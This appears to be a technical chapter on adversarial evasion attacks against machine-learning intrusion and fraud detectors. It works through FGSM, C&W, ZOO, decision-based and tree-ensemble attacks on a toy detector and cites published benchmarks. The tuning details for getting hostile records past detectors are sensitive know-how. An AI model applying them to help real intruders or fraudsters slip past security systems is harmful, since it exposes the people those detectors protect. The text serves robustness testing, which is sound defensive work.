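FGSM can also turn counts into fractions or negative numbers. With the z-score budget in the table above, a probe of one packet could become one of 2.5 or −0.5 packets. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes an attack library that can clip altered inputs to their valid range, which would prevent the negative count but not the fraction. Rounding and other repairs can make such a row valid, but they may also undo the evasion.

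### Reading an FGSM score

A successful FGSM attack, though crude, proves that the model has a weakness because it produces a specific altered record that the model gets wrong. If FGSM gets 60% of hostile records past a detector, the best attack with the same limit on changes to each record must get at least 60% past it.

A high FGSM score may reflect a model's general fragility more than the attacker's skill, so it needs to be compared with the effect of random noise of the same maximum size. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for a PGD attack on three intrusion detectors, using z-scores. On one dataset, at ε = 0.05, PGD changed the predictions of TabICL, a pretrained model for tables, 35 percentage points more often than noise did. At ε = 0.5, the difference was less than one point because noise alone fooled the model almost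 as often.

A large budget can also change what the record represents. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM reduced an image classifier's accuracy almost to zero at the largest budgets, but people couldn't recognise those images either. Similarly, with ε = 0.5 an attacker could reduce the toy record's share of failed connections from 0.6 to 0.1. The detector would miss the record, but activity with so few failed connections might hardly count as a scan.

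A low FGSM success rate is much weaker evidence of robustness than a high rate is of vulnerability. Linear models are the exception, because no other L∞ attack can do better on them. On a neural network, FGSM may have overshot or followed a slope that soon changed direction. It may also have found no usable slope, a problem known as gradient masking.

Mądry and colleagues give an example of an unreliable FGSM result. An earlier study had reported 70% accuracy on images when each pixel could change by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, which would fool any classifier. Similarly, in a min-max-scaled table with ε = 0.5, an attacker can set every column to 0.5 and make all records identical. If a detector still scores well under FGSM at that budget, it is only because FGSM missed this simple attack.

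Low scores are even less informative when the model has trained on FGSM examples. Mądry and colleagues found that image classifiers trained this way with a large ε learned to handle FGSM's limited set of changes but had no robustness to PGD. Gurung, Ghimire and Amsaad (2025), in *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training*, report that FGSM cut an XGBoost intrusion detector's accuracy from 95.4% to 39.4%, and that training on FGSM examples restored it to 94.5%. They used the same attack for training and testing, so the recovery is little evidence of robustness to other attacks. Their description of the method also omits the value of ε and how they obtained a gradient from a model built from decision trees, which makes even the initial fall hard to compare with other results.

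## How does C&W find a smaller change?

The C&W attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the size of that change is the main result. Unlike FGSM, it has no budget. Carlini and Wagner designed a version for the L2 norm and built versions for two other norms on it.

### The shortest route to the boundary

On the toy detector, the smallest L2 change has a formula. The boundary between "attack" and "normal" is the flat surface where the log-odds are zero, and the shortest route to a flat surface meets it at a right angle. Each feature therefore changes in proportion to its weight, and the length of the route is the log-odds divided by the length of the weight vector:

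0.4 / √(2² + 1² + 3²) = 0.4 / √14 ≈ 0.107.

This takes the hostile record from (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) to about (0.443, 0.429, 0.514). The slightest further push gets it past the detector.

The FGSM step at ε = 0.1 has an L2 length of 0.1 × √3 ≈ 0.173, which is 62% longer than the C&W change. Most of the difference is overshoot, since an ε of 0.067 would have been enough and has an L2 length of 0.115. The rest comes from the direction, because FGSM changes duration and failed connections by the same amount, although duration has only a third of the weight.

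Which attack makes the smaller change depends on the norm. C&W lowers the share of failed connections by 0.086, which exceeds an L∞ limit of 0.07. FGSM can evade the detector within that limit.

### Distance plus a penalty

A neural network's boundary curves, so the attacker has to search for the nearest point on it. Gradient methods can't work with the label directly, because a label jumps from one value to another and has no slope. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a quantity f that is zero or less only when the model gives the label the attacker wants. The attack then minimises

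‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

where ‖δ‖² is the squared L2 length of the change and c sets how much f counts relative to distance.

They calculate f from the logits, the raw scores a neural network gives each label before it converts them to probabilities. If Zₜ is the logit of the wanted label, then

f(x') = max(largest other logit − Zₜ, −κ).

For a detector with two labels, the difference between the logits is z, the log-odds of "attack", so f is max(z, −κ). The margin κ is usually zero, in which case the toy record starts with f = 0.4. As the log-odds fall, f falls with them until both reach zero, and then f stays at zero even if the log-odds keep falling. This shape is called a hinge. Moving past the boundary would add distance without lowering f, so the search settles at the boundary.

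Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the general form of the −ln p loss. When a model is confident, its probabilities barely respond to small changes in the input, so the attacker needs a huge c to start the search. Near the boundary, the slope is about half a million times steeper, and the same c makes f far outweigh the distance term. Logits change at a fairly steady rate during the search, so a single c can work throughout.

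### Choosing c

If c is too small, the search stops before the label changes. With c = 0.03, the minimum for the toy record is at log-odds of 0.19, so the detector still flags the record. The log-odds at the minimum are 0.4 − 7c until c reaches about 0.057, and for any larger c the minimum is at the boundary.

On a neural network, too large a c can also make the search end at a larger change than necessary, because the first steps move quickly towards the wanted label and do little to limit distance. In Carlini and Wagner's test on handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded, but the changes grew larger.

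The attack therefore uses a binary search to find the smallest c that works, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. In 70% of cases, the smallest working c gave a change within 5% of the best change that any c produced.

### Keeping values in range

Every altered feature must stay between 0 and 1. Cutting off values that leave this range can disrupt the search, so Carlini and Wagner write each feature as

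x' = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

and search over w instead. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x' stays in range whatever the value of w. A w of 0 gives a feature value of 0.5, and a w of 1 gives 0.88.

This substitution suits pixels better than some table columns. The slope of x' with respect to w is 2x'(1 − x'), which is 0.5 in the middle of the range but close to zero at either end. On a scale from 0 to 10,000 euros, a payment of 10 euros has a value of 0.001 and a slope of about 0.002. Yes-or-no columns are always 0 or 1, the two ends of the range. The search may need many steps to change features with such small slopes.

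### The cost of the search

Carlini and Wagner use Adam, an optimiser often used to train neural networks, which adapts the step size for each variable. Two simpler optimisers found equally good results but took longer. The full search tries 20 values of c with 10,000 Adam steps for each, or 200,000 gradient calculations per input, compared with one for FGSM.

Much of that effort is a safety margin, since 92% of the time Adam came within 5% of the best result in 1,000 steps. The search can still get stuck in a local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner also suggest starting from several random points near the original. None of their attacks took more than a few minutes per input. ZOO later used the same objective with estimated gradients.

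A C&W result also needs a different kind of score. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM from minimum-norm attacks such as C&W. With no limit on the size of the change, a minimum-norm attack may succeed on every record, so a 100% success rate is little help in judging a detector. The sizes of the changes are more useful. If half the records need an L2 change of 0.2 or less, the attack has a 50% success rate at a budget of 0.2, and the same run gives the rate for every other budget.

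### The confidence margin, κ

With κ = 0, the altered toy record lies just past the boundary, where the probability of "attack" is almost exactly 0.5. With κ = 1, the search continues until the log-odds reach −1. The record becomes (0.3, 0.5, 0.3) and the probability falls to 0.27, but the L2 change grows from 0.107 to 0.374.

An attacker who works on a surrogate may need that margin, because the real detector's boundary is in a slightly different place. Suppose the earlier surrogate, with weights of (1.6, −0.5, 3.4), gives the hostile record log-odds of 0.3. C&W with κ = 0 lowers the surrogate's log-odds to zero but the real detector's only to 0.11, so the real detector still flags the record. With κ = 0.2, the real detector's log-odds fall to −0.08 and the record passes.

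Carlini and Wagner tested this on two image classifiers, each trained on half of a set of handwritten digits. The share of adversarial examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. This value can't be assumed to hold for other models, because κ is measured in logits, whose scale varies between models.

### Breaking defensive distillation

C&W became a benchmark because it broke defensive distillation, a defence that had seemed very strong. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed the defence in 2016 and reported that it cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains one network, then trains a second of the same design on the first one's probabilities. During training, both networks divide their logits by a "temperature", such as 100, before converting them to probabilities. After training, the second network skips that division.

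As a result, its logits are far larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner measured an average total size of 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. The probabilities then become so extreme that the computer rounds them to exactly 0 or 1, and the gradient of the usual loss vanishes.

Multiplying the toy detector's weights and bias by 100 has the same effect. The hostile record's log-odds become 40, and its probability of "attack" differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. An ordinary 32-bit calculation rounds this probability to 1, so the gradient (p − 1) × w is zero and FGSM doesn't change the record. The multiplication doesn't move the boundary, so a change of 0.107 still reaches it. C&W can find that change because it works from the logits.

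Against distilled networks, C&W succeeded on every image. The average L2 change for a randomly chosen target label rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on handwritten digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on small colour photographs. Distillation therefore made attacks somewhat harder, but much less so than expected from the 0.5% figure. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network with κ = 40 also transferred to a distilled one almost every time.

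### The original comparison with FGSM

Carlini and Wagner compared the L∞ version of their attack with FGSM and an iterated FGSM. Plain gradient descent works badly with the L∞ norm because the norm measures only the largest change, so the change to one feature shrinks while the change to another grows. The L∞ version penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% at a time until the threshold can go no lower.

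The table shows results for randomly chosen target labels on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (the colour photographs). FGSM could use any step size ε, so it failed only when no step size produced the target label. The average sizes include only successful attacks.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST average L∞ size | CIFAR success | CIFAR average L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 100% | 0.16 | 100% | 0.013 |
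| Iterated FGSM | 100% | 0.19 | 100% | 0.014 |
| FGSM | 42% | 0.26 | 51% | 0.029 |

The iterated version closed most of the gap, so FGSM did worse mainly because it takes only one step. These attacks had to produce one particular wrong label out of nine, but a hostile record sent to a two-label detector has only one possible wrong label, "normal". When Carlini and Wagner counted only the easiest of the nine labels for each image, FGSM succeeded on 100% of the digits and 99% of the photographs, though its changes were still about 1.6 to 1.7 times as large as C&W's. On a two-label detector, C&W's advantage may therefore be more in the size of the change than in the success rate.

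Newer attacks now do better than C&W on images. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks 102 attack implementations and names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as consistently the best attacks. Results can depend as much on the software as on the attack. APGD, an adaptive form of PGD, scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another on a measure of how close it came to the best known result.

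### C&W on tables

*TabAttackBench* tests whether C&W's advantage carries over to tabular data by running FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W against logistic regression, a small neural network and two transformers. DeepFool treats the model as linear near the record, moves the record to where the boundary would be if that were true, and repeats if necessary. The benchmark's eleven datasets range from census records to particle physics, but none covers fraud or network intrusion.

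The benchmark measures success and how conspicuous the altered rows are. A row is more conspicuous if:

- it is far from the original in L2 distance
- many of its columns have changed
- it is a statistical outlier
- its changes are large for columns that normally vary little.

These selected results show each attack's success rate, with the average L2 change in brackets. FGSM used ε = 0.3, and all numerical columns ranged from 0 to 1.

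| Dataset and model | FGSM | C&W | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs (physics), neural network | 87% (1.30) | 100% (0.07) | 100% (0.02) |
| Electricity, neural network | 100% (0.71) | 99% (0.07) | 99% (0.05) |
| Adult (census), logistic regression | 100% (1.96) | 20% (0.05) | 83% (0.41) |
| jm1 (software defects), logistic regression | 96% (0.69) | 19% (0.00) | 34% (0.23) |
| phoneme (speech), logistic regression | 66% (0.65) | 29% (0.00) | 100% (0.39) |

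On the two neural networks, C&W succeeded nearly every time with much smaller changes than FGSM. FGSM's fixed ε exaggerates the gap, but C&W's changes were still smaller when ε was reduced. On Higgs, FGSM's success levelled off at an ε of 0.07, which allows an L2 change of at most 0.37, about five times C&W's average. C&W's rows also looked more normal. On Electricity, where FGSM, DeepFool and C&W had almost the same success rate, 78% of FGSM's rows were outliers, compared with 25% of DeepFool's and 4% of C&W's.

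C&W does much worse on logistic regression. On jm1 and phoneme, its "success rate" equals the share of rows that the model already got wrong, and its average change is zero to four decimal places, so it effectively found no new changes that fool the model. The search must be at fault, because logistic regression has a flat boundary with a simple formula for the nearest point on it, and FGSM fooled the same jm1 model on 96% of rows.

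He and colleagues used 10 search steps and a starting c of 0.001, but don't say how many optimiser steps they ran for each c. The search may have stopped too early, and the tanh substitution could have made this worse if many columns were close to 0 or 1. A tester who relied on C&W alone would have called these models robust. He and colleagues conclude that DeepFool offers the best balance of success and subtlety, and that C&W is the least consistent of the five attacks.

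### When rounding undoes the attack

C&W treats every feature as continuous, but counts of packets, purchases and failed connections are whole numbers. With κ = 0, the altered record is so close to the decision boundary that rounding the counts can move it back across.

Suppose each of the three toy features must be a multiple of 0.02, as the share of failed connections is when a record covers 50 connections. C&W's record then rounds to (0.44, 0.42, 0.52), which has log-odds of 0.02, so the detector flags it again. The FGSM record at ε = 0.1, (0.4, 0.5, 0.5), needs no rounding and still passes.

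Rounding can erase the change in a coarser column. If a column counts a customer's purchases in the last day and ranges from 0 to 20, one purchase equals 0.05 after scaling, and any change smaller than 0.025 rounds back to the original count.

Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, measured this effect on images, whose pixels take whole-number brightness levels. Rounding cut the success rate of C&W's L2 version from 100% to 10% on a large classifier of photographs. FGSM's rate on handwritten digits barely changed, from 98.61% to 98.58%. The two attacks were tested on different models, so the figures don't compare them directly. A test of BIM gives better evidence that closeness to the boundary is the cause. Rounding undid none of the original BIM's successes, but it undid 90% of them in a library version that pulled each altered image back towards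 the boundary.

An attacker can allow for rounding by raising κ. On the toy detector, rounding to multiples of 0.02 moves each feature by at most 0.01 and the log-odds by at most 0.06, so κ = 0.1 is always enough. This raises the L2 change from 0.107 to 0.134. Carlini and Wagner instead round first, then adjust one value at a time until the attack works again. For the toy record, lowering the rounded packet rate from 0.44 to 0.42 is enough, and the total change is 0.115. Carlini and Wagner included rounding in their success rates and report that this repair never failed. Bu and colleagues found that the repair recovered much of the loss from rounding on handwritten digits without making the changes larger.

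The direction of rounding also affects whether an attack succeeds. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) describes an attack for tabular data that rounds whole-number features back towards their original values, which keeps the change within its size limit. On the toy detector, this rule would make any κ = 0 attack that needed rounding fail, because moving any of the three features back raises the log-odds above zero.

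## How does ZOO test a model that gives no gradients?

ZOO runs the C&W search on a model when the attacker can query it but can't see its internals. C&W needs the model's logits and gradients. ZOO calculates the logits from the scores the model returns, and estimates the gradients by changing one feature at a time and comparing the resulting scores.

### From scores back to logits

The C&W objective adds the squared distance to c × f, where f depends on the gap between two logits. An outsider sees only probabilities, so Chen and colleagues take the natural logarithm of each score. For a record that only has to lose its true label, they use

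f(x) = max(ln p(true label) − largest ln p(any other label), −κ).

A neural network turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Taking logarithms turns that division into subtracting the same amount for every label, which cancels out in f. The gap between the log probabilities therefore equals the gap between the logits. For the hostile record on the toy detector, ln 0.599 − ln 0.401 ≈ 0.4, which is the log-odds calculated earlier.

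The logarithm has no finite value when a score is exactly zero. If every tree in a random forest assigns a record a probability of 1 of being an attack, the forest's score for "normal" is 0, and f becomes infinite. Software has to replace the zero with a tiny positive number before ZOO can continue.

### Two queries for each slope

To estimate the slope for feature i, ZOO raises that feature by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and divides the difference in f by the distance between the two points:

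ĝᵢ = (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h.

Here eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i, so only that feature changes. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001 in all their experiments. On the toy detector, this gives:

| Feature | f after adding h | f after subtracting h | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet rate | 0.4002 | 0.3998 | 2 |
| Duration | 0.3999 | 0.4001 | −1 |
| Failed connections | 0.4003 | 0.3997 | 3 |

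Six queries recover the weights exactly because the log-odds of a logistic regression are linear in the features. The same queries also give the bias, which is −2 because the log-odds are 0.4 and the weighted features add up to 2.4. The attacker then has the whole model. A neural network's slopes vary from point to point, so the estimates are only approximate, but on a smooth model halving h cuts the error to about a quarter.

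Such a small h requires very precise scores. If a service rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, all six queries on the toy detector return 0.60, and every estimated slope is zero. Random variation can cause even larger errors. If one of the two probabilities for failed connections is off by 0.01, the estimated slope is wrong by about 200, when the true slope is 3. With h = 0.1, the same error shifts the estimate by only about 0.2, and rounding to two decimals still gives a slope of 3.1. A payment service that reports whole-number risk scores, as Stripe does, could therefore look robust to ZOO at h = 0.0001 only because its scores are coarse.

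### Updating one feature at a time

Estimating every slope takes two queries per feature, so an eight-field NetFlow record takes 16 queries and a flow record with 80 features takes 160. Inception-v3, an image classifier, has 268,203 pixel values as inputs, so one full gradient would take 536,406 queries. A search may need hundreds of gradients.

Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the slopes for 128 randomly chosen features at a time and update those features immediately, without waiting for the full gradient. The updates use a coordinate-wise form of Adam, which keeps separate running averages of the slope and squared slope for each feature. The step is the first average divided by the square root of the second, multiplied by a step size such as 0.01.

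On a feature's first update, the slope's size cancels out, so the feature moves almost exactly 0.01 in the direction that lowers the objective. The first updates on the toy detector move the record from (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.49, 0.41, 0.59), although one weight is three times as large as another. Rough slope estimates can therefore be good enough if their signs are right. Later updates balance f against distance, and with a suitable c the search ends near the C&W answer, 0.107 from the original record.

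The total number of queries is still large. A search that updates each of a record's 80 features 1,000 times uses 160,000 queries for one value of c, or 1.44 million for nine values.

For large images, Chen and colleagues also search over a small, coarse image and enlarge the result, then concentrate on the regions that have changed most. This shortcut works because neighbouring pixels tend to matter together. A tester can't shrink a table of flow records this way, because neighbouring columns may be unrelated, but with 80 columns there is little need to.

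### How close ZOO comes to C&W

Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with C&W on the same image classifiers. They also trained a surrogate model, attacked it with FGSM and C&W, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the real model. The table gives success rates when any wrong label counted as a success, which matches the task on a two-label detector. The average L2 change is in brackets. They didn't report an L2 size for FGSM, which limits the L∞ change instead.

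| Attack | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| C&W with full access | 100% (1.48) | 100% (0.18) |
| ZOO | 100% (1.50) | 100% (0.20) |
| FGSM through a surrogate | 40.6% | 76.1% |
| C&W through a surrogate | 33.3% (3.61) | 25.3% (2.97) |

ZOO matched C&W's success rate with changes only 1% larger on the digits and 11% larger on the photographs. It took about three times as long on the digits and 17 times as long on the photographs. When the attack had to produce a specific wrong label, ZOO still succeeded on 98.9% of the digits and 96.8% of the photographs.

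The comparison with surrogates is less evenly matched. The surrogate had the same design as the target, which should have helped it, but Chen and colleagues trained it on only 150 images and variations of them, while ZOO could make up to 768,000 queries per digit for each value of c. ZOO beat this surrogate, but a better-trained one might have done much better.

On Inception-v3, ZOO fooled the model on 88.9% of 150 images, compared with 100% for C&W, and its average change to the image was about three times as large. ZOO ran for at most 1,500 rounds, or about 384,000 queries, per image and used only one value of c.

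### A tree looks flat

Chen and colleagues write that ZOO can in principle attack other classifiers that take the same inputs and return the same kind of scores. A decision tree meets both conditions, but the theory behind ZOO's convergence assumes a smooth function, and a tree's score changes in steps.

Suppose a decision tree gives "attack" a probability of 0.9 if the share of failed connections exceeds 0.55, and 0.2 otherwise. A hostile record has a share of 0.6. With h = 0.0001, ZOO queries the tree at 0.6001 and 0.5999. Both scores are 0.9, so the estimated slope is zero. The slope of the distance term is also zero at the starting point, so ZOO never changes the record. The attack fails, even though lowering the share to 0.55 would evade the tree.

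With h = 0.2, the queries are at 0.8 and 0.4, on opposite sides of the threshold. The log-odds are ln 9 ≈ 2.20 at 0.8 and ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39 at 0.4. With κ = 0, f cannot fall below zero, so the estimate is

(2.20 − 0) / 0.4 ≈ 5.5.

If κ is 1.39 or more, f keeps the negative value and the estimate is about 9. Either way, ZOO now lowers the share of failed connections, and with a large enough c it crosses the threshold in five or six steps.

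The estimate of 5.5 depends on h and doesn't match the tree's slope at any point. With h = 0.05 it would be 22, and with any smaller h it would be zero. On a smooth model, a smaller h gives a better estimate until rounding errors become significant. On a tree, a small h usually gives no information, and a large one turns the steps into a gradual slope. That slope continues past the threshold, so the search may go beyond 0.55 and report a larger change than the tree requires.

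ZOO does no better than FGSM did against the Fraud Detection Handbook's two-question tree with the 221-euro payment. If the amounts in the data range from 0 to 10,000 euros, h = 0.0001 corresponds to one euro, so ZOO tries 220 and 222 euros, and the tree flags both.

### When a bigger h still fails

A larger h helps only if the two queries return usefully different scores. A record with 0.9 failed connections is 0.35 from the one-test tree's threshold, so with h = 0.2 both queries again return the same score. Yes-or-no columns are harder still. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) notes that tree-building software generally puts the threshold for such a column at 0.5. Moving a 0 or a 1 by 0.2 never reaches that threshold.

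A large h can also stall the search. Suppose a tree flags only flows with a duration between 0.55 and 0.75, and the hostile flow has a duration of 0.6. With h = 0.2, ZOO queries durations of 0.4 and 0.8, and both evade the detector. With κ = 0, f is zero at both points, so the estimated slope is zero. The search stalls despite the two successful evasions because ZOO uses these queries only to estimate the slope.

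Software defaults make these failures easy to miss. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation, *art.attacks.evasion*, gives ZOO a default h of 0.0001. Holistic AI's documentation, *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack*, gives a default of 0.2, which is 2,000 times as large. Two engineers who attacked the same one-test tree with these values could reach opposite conclusions about it.

ZOO's result also depends on how many values of c it tries and how many steps it takes. By default, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox tries one value of c, 0.001, for 10 steps. At that value, the best point for the C&W objective on the toy detector has log-odds of 0.393, so even this simple logistic regression should still flag the record after the search. Holistic AI's defaults allow ten values of c and 20 steps for each, but update only one feature per step, so at least 60 features of an 80-feature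 record stay unchanged for each value of c.

A low ZOO success rate on a tree ensemble may therefore be an artefact of h or the query limit. An ensemble with hundreds of trees has more thresholds, so a small h will sometimes cross one, but many of the estimated slopes will still be zero. If the success rate rises sharply as h increases, the earlier attacks failed because h was too small. If it stays low at several values of h, the tester still needs an attack that doesn't depend on slopes.

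### Attacks that use only labels

The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), needs only the model's final label. It starts from an input that already fools the model, however far it is from the original. It takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance the same, then a small step towards the original. If the new input still fools the model, the attack keeps it, and otherwise it tries again. These steps form a random walk along the border between two labels that gradually approaches the original input.

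In Brendel and colleagues' tests, the Boundary Attack's median squared L2 change was 64% larger than C&W's on handwritten digits but 25% smaller on small colour photographs. They developed it partly because some defences keep a model's output flat around each input, which hides both real and estimated gradients. A decision tree's output is also flat everywhere between its thresholds.

HopSkipJump makes better use of each label. In each round, as Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, describe, the attack:

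1. finds the border by repeatedly halving the line between the original input and one that fools the model
2. tries small random changes around that point and uses the resulting labels to estimate which direction leads away from the original label
3. steps in that direction, halving the step until the new input fools the model.

On the toy detector, an attacker might start from the normal record (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) and repeatedly halve the line between it and the hostile record. This leads to a border point near (0.355, 0.4, 0.564), which is 0.150 from the hostile record. Ten queries locate that point to within a thousandth of the line's length. Later rounds can reduce the distance towards the minimum of 0.107.

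The table shows median L2 changes on one classifier of small colour photographs, where any wrong label counted.

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

HopSkipJump did better with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack with 20,000, and the review *Back in Black* (2021) describes it as an improvement on that attack. HopSkipJump suits detectors that return only "approved" or "declined". It can also cross a decision tree's thresholds, because it starts on the other side of the decision boundary instead of searching for a slope near the original record.

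### Random search with scores

The Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) has the same access to the model as ZOO but doesn't estimate gradients. It sets a limit ε on the perturbation, changes a randomly placed square of pixels by as much as the limit allows, and keeps the change if it makes the model less confident in the true label. It repeats this with smaller and smaller squares until the predicted label changes or the queries run out.

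On Inception-v3, with an L∞ budget of 0.05, the attack failed on 0.3% of images and needed 197 queries on average when it succeeded. ZOO's limit was much higher, at 384,000 queries, but the two attacks had different tasks. An L∞ budget of 0.05 on so many pixels permits an L2 change of up to 26, about 20 times ZOO's average. ZOO uses many of its queries to make the change smaller. Andriushchenko and colleagues left ZOO out of their comparison because attacks that minimise the change need significantly more queries than attacks that only have to keep it within a fixed budget.

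Random search also works better than following gradients when the gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that Mądry's team had trained against L∞ attacks, but they used an L2 budget of 2.5. The classifier kept 36.0% accuracy against PGD, even after 100 restarts, and 32.4% against Bandits, which estimates gradients from scores. Square, which uses random search, reduced its accuracy to 2.4%.

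The squares suit image classifiers, which apply small filters to neighbouring pixels. Table columns have no such arrangement, but the method doesn't depend on squares. On another image model, ResNet-50, a version that changed scattered pixels independently still succeeded on every image, though it needed about 400 queries on average instead of 73. On the one-test tree, a budget of 0.1 lets the search try a share of 0.5, which passes immediately.

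Square has largely replaced ZOO in fixed-budget tests of image classifiers. It is part of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version of AutoAttack runs PGD, two forms of APGD, DeepFool and Square by default, but not ZOO.

### Attacks built for trees

A tester who has the trees can read the thresholds directly from them. All values between two neighbouring thresholds give the same score, so the attack has to consider only a finite number of regions, though that number can be very large. An ensemble with ten thresholds in each of eight columns divides the possible records into 11⁸, or about 214 million, regions.

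Kantchelian and colleagues find the smallest change that evades the model by solving a mixed-integer linear program, which consists of linear equations and inequalities in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Each threshold test becomes a variable that is 0 or 1. The constraints keep these variables consistent, so that a packet rate below 0.3 also counts as below 0.5. They also select exactly one leaf, or end point, in each tree and require the leaf scores to add up to a total that gives the wrong label. A solver then searches for the record closest to the original that meets all the constraints.

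If the solver finishes, it guarantees that no smaller change can evade the model under the chosen norm, which a failed ZOO run cannot do. The constraints can also force each group of one-hot columns to contain a single 1. But the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, and large ensembles can take a long time.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested seven models on telling handwritten 2s from 6s. Boosted trees and a random forest had error rates of 0.25% and 0.20%, but they were the easiest models to evade under every norm. The search for the smallest change that fools a model was approximate for the neural network and the kernel support vector machine, which slightly favours them in the comparison. But the tree models also did worse than two logistic regressions, for which the search was exact. One image task can't establish a general ranking, but it shows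 that a model without useful gradients can be very easy to fool.

They also developed a faster method that resembles ZOO but has no fixed h. For each feature, it calculates the score for every range of values between thresholds, then makes the single change that helps most. It repeats this until the label changes. On the one-test tree, it finds the range below 0.55 immediately, whether the record starts at 0.6 or 0.9. Because it changes one feature at a time, it can miss cases where two features have to change together.

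*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) searches over leaves instead. A record reaches one leaf in each tree, so in an ensemble of 200 trees it has a list of 200 leaves. The attack starts from a record that the model already misclassifies and considers lists that differ in one leaf. Among those that the model still misclassifies, it chooses the one closest to the original record. It repeats this until no such change brings it closer. Reaching a new leaf may change several features at once, which helps the search escape some of the local minima where single-feature methods get stuck.

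Zhang and colleagues compared this attack with the exact search, HopSkipJump and Cube. Cube is a random search that changes a few features by the maximum allowed amount and keeps changes that lower the model's confidence in the true label. They didn't include ZOO because they regard gradient-based methods as inapplicable to trees. The table gives the average L∞ change needed to fool boosted trees on four datasets, with the time per record in brackets. All features ranged from 0 to 1.

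| Dataset | Exact search | Leaf search | Cube | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnoses | 0.056 (0.08 s) | 0.059 (0.002 s) | 0.080 (0.24 s) | 0.078 (0.07 s) |
| Forest cover | 0.028 (10 min) | 0.032 (0.04 s) | 0.036 (0.96 s) | 0.074 (0.21 s) |
| Web spam | 0.0008 (28 s) | 0.001 (0.05 s) | 0.003 (0.87 s) | 0.023 (0.45 s) |
| Higgs (physics) | 0.004 (52 min) | 0.004 (0.04 s) | 0.005 (0.86 s) | 0.012 (0.16 s) |

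The leaf search came within 25% of the exact answer on all four datasets and took a fraction of a second. On random forests, its average L2 change was within 7% of the exact minimum on all nine datasets. HopSkipJump crossed the thresholds but often stopped at a poor solution because an ensemble's decision boundary is jagged. On web spam, its average change was 29 times the exact minimum.

Engineers who have the trees can therefore use the leaf search for routine tests and the exact search on a sample of records. If they have only scores, Cube is a more natural choice than ZOO, but it isn't always reliable. On a small breast-cancer dataset, its average change was more than twice the minimum.

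## Why did these three become standard tests?

FGSM, C&W and ZOO are standard to different degrees. Intrusion researchers use FGSM most, and C&W is a popular starting point for new attacks on tabular data. ZOO is rare in published intrusion studies, but a major software library uses it in its examples for tree ensembles.

### How often researchers use them

Alatawi lists 29 earlier studies of machine-learning intrusion detectors and marks which of seven attacks each used. Dyrmishi and colleagues review 53 papers that introduced 61 new attacks on tabular models, many of them adapted from image attacks. The table shows how often each older attack appears in the two sources. The last column leaves out attacks that combine several methods.

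| Attack | Used in 29 earlier intrusion studies | Adapted in 61 new tabular attacks |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 17 | 0 |
| BIM (iterated FGSM) | not counted | 2 |
| PGD | 8 | 4 |
| C&W | 7 | 4 |
| DeepFool | 7 | 1 |
| JSMA | 7 | 2 |
| ZOO | 2 | 2 |
| HopSkipJump | 1 | 1 |

The FGSM figure includes one study that Alatawi describes in the text but doesn't mark in the table. JSMA, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, changes a few influential features at a time.

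Only one of the 29 studies used all three attacks. C&W was no more common than DeepFool or JSMA. Alatawi chose these studies as related work, so they may not represent the whole field, but FGSM's lead is large enough that another selection would probably show it too.

The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues shows which attacks researchers choose to build on. It can't show how often attacks are used day to day, because it excludes papers that only run established ones. C&W is easy to modify because it minimises the sum of two terms, a distance and a penalty, and a researcher can change either one. One adaptation in the review weights each feature by how hard that feature is to change.

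Suppose an intruder can easily lengthen flows, so the tester gives squared changes in duration a tenth of their normal weight. On the toy detector, the best attack then lengthens the flow by 0.174 and lowers the share of failed connections by 0.052, compared with 0.029 and 0.086 for ordinary C&W.

### Free code

FGSM, C&W and ZOO are also older than the tabular attacks in the review, the earliest of which dates from 2018, a year after ZOO. Researchers who wanted to test a detector before then had to borrow attacks from image research, and free libraries soon made this easy.

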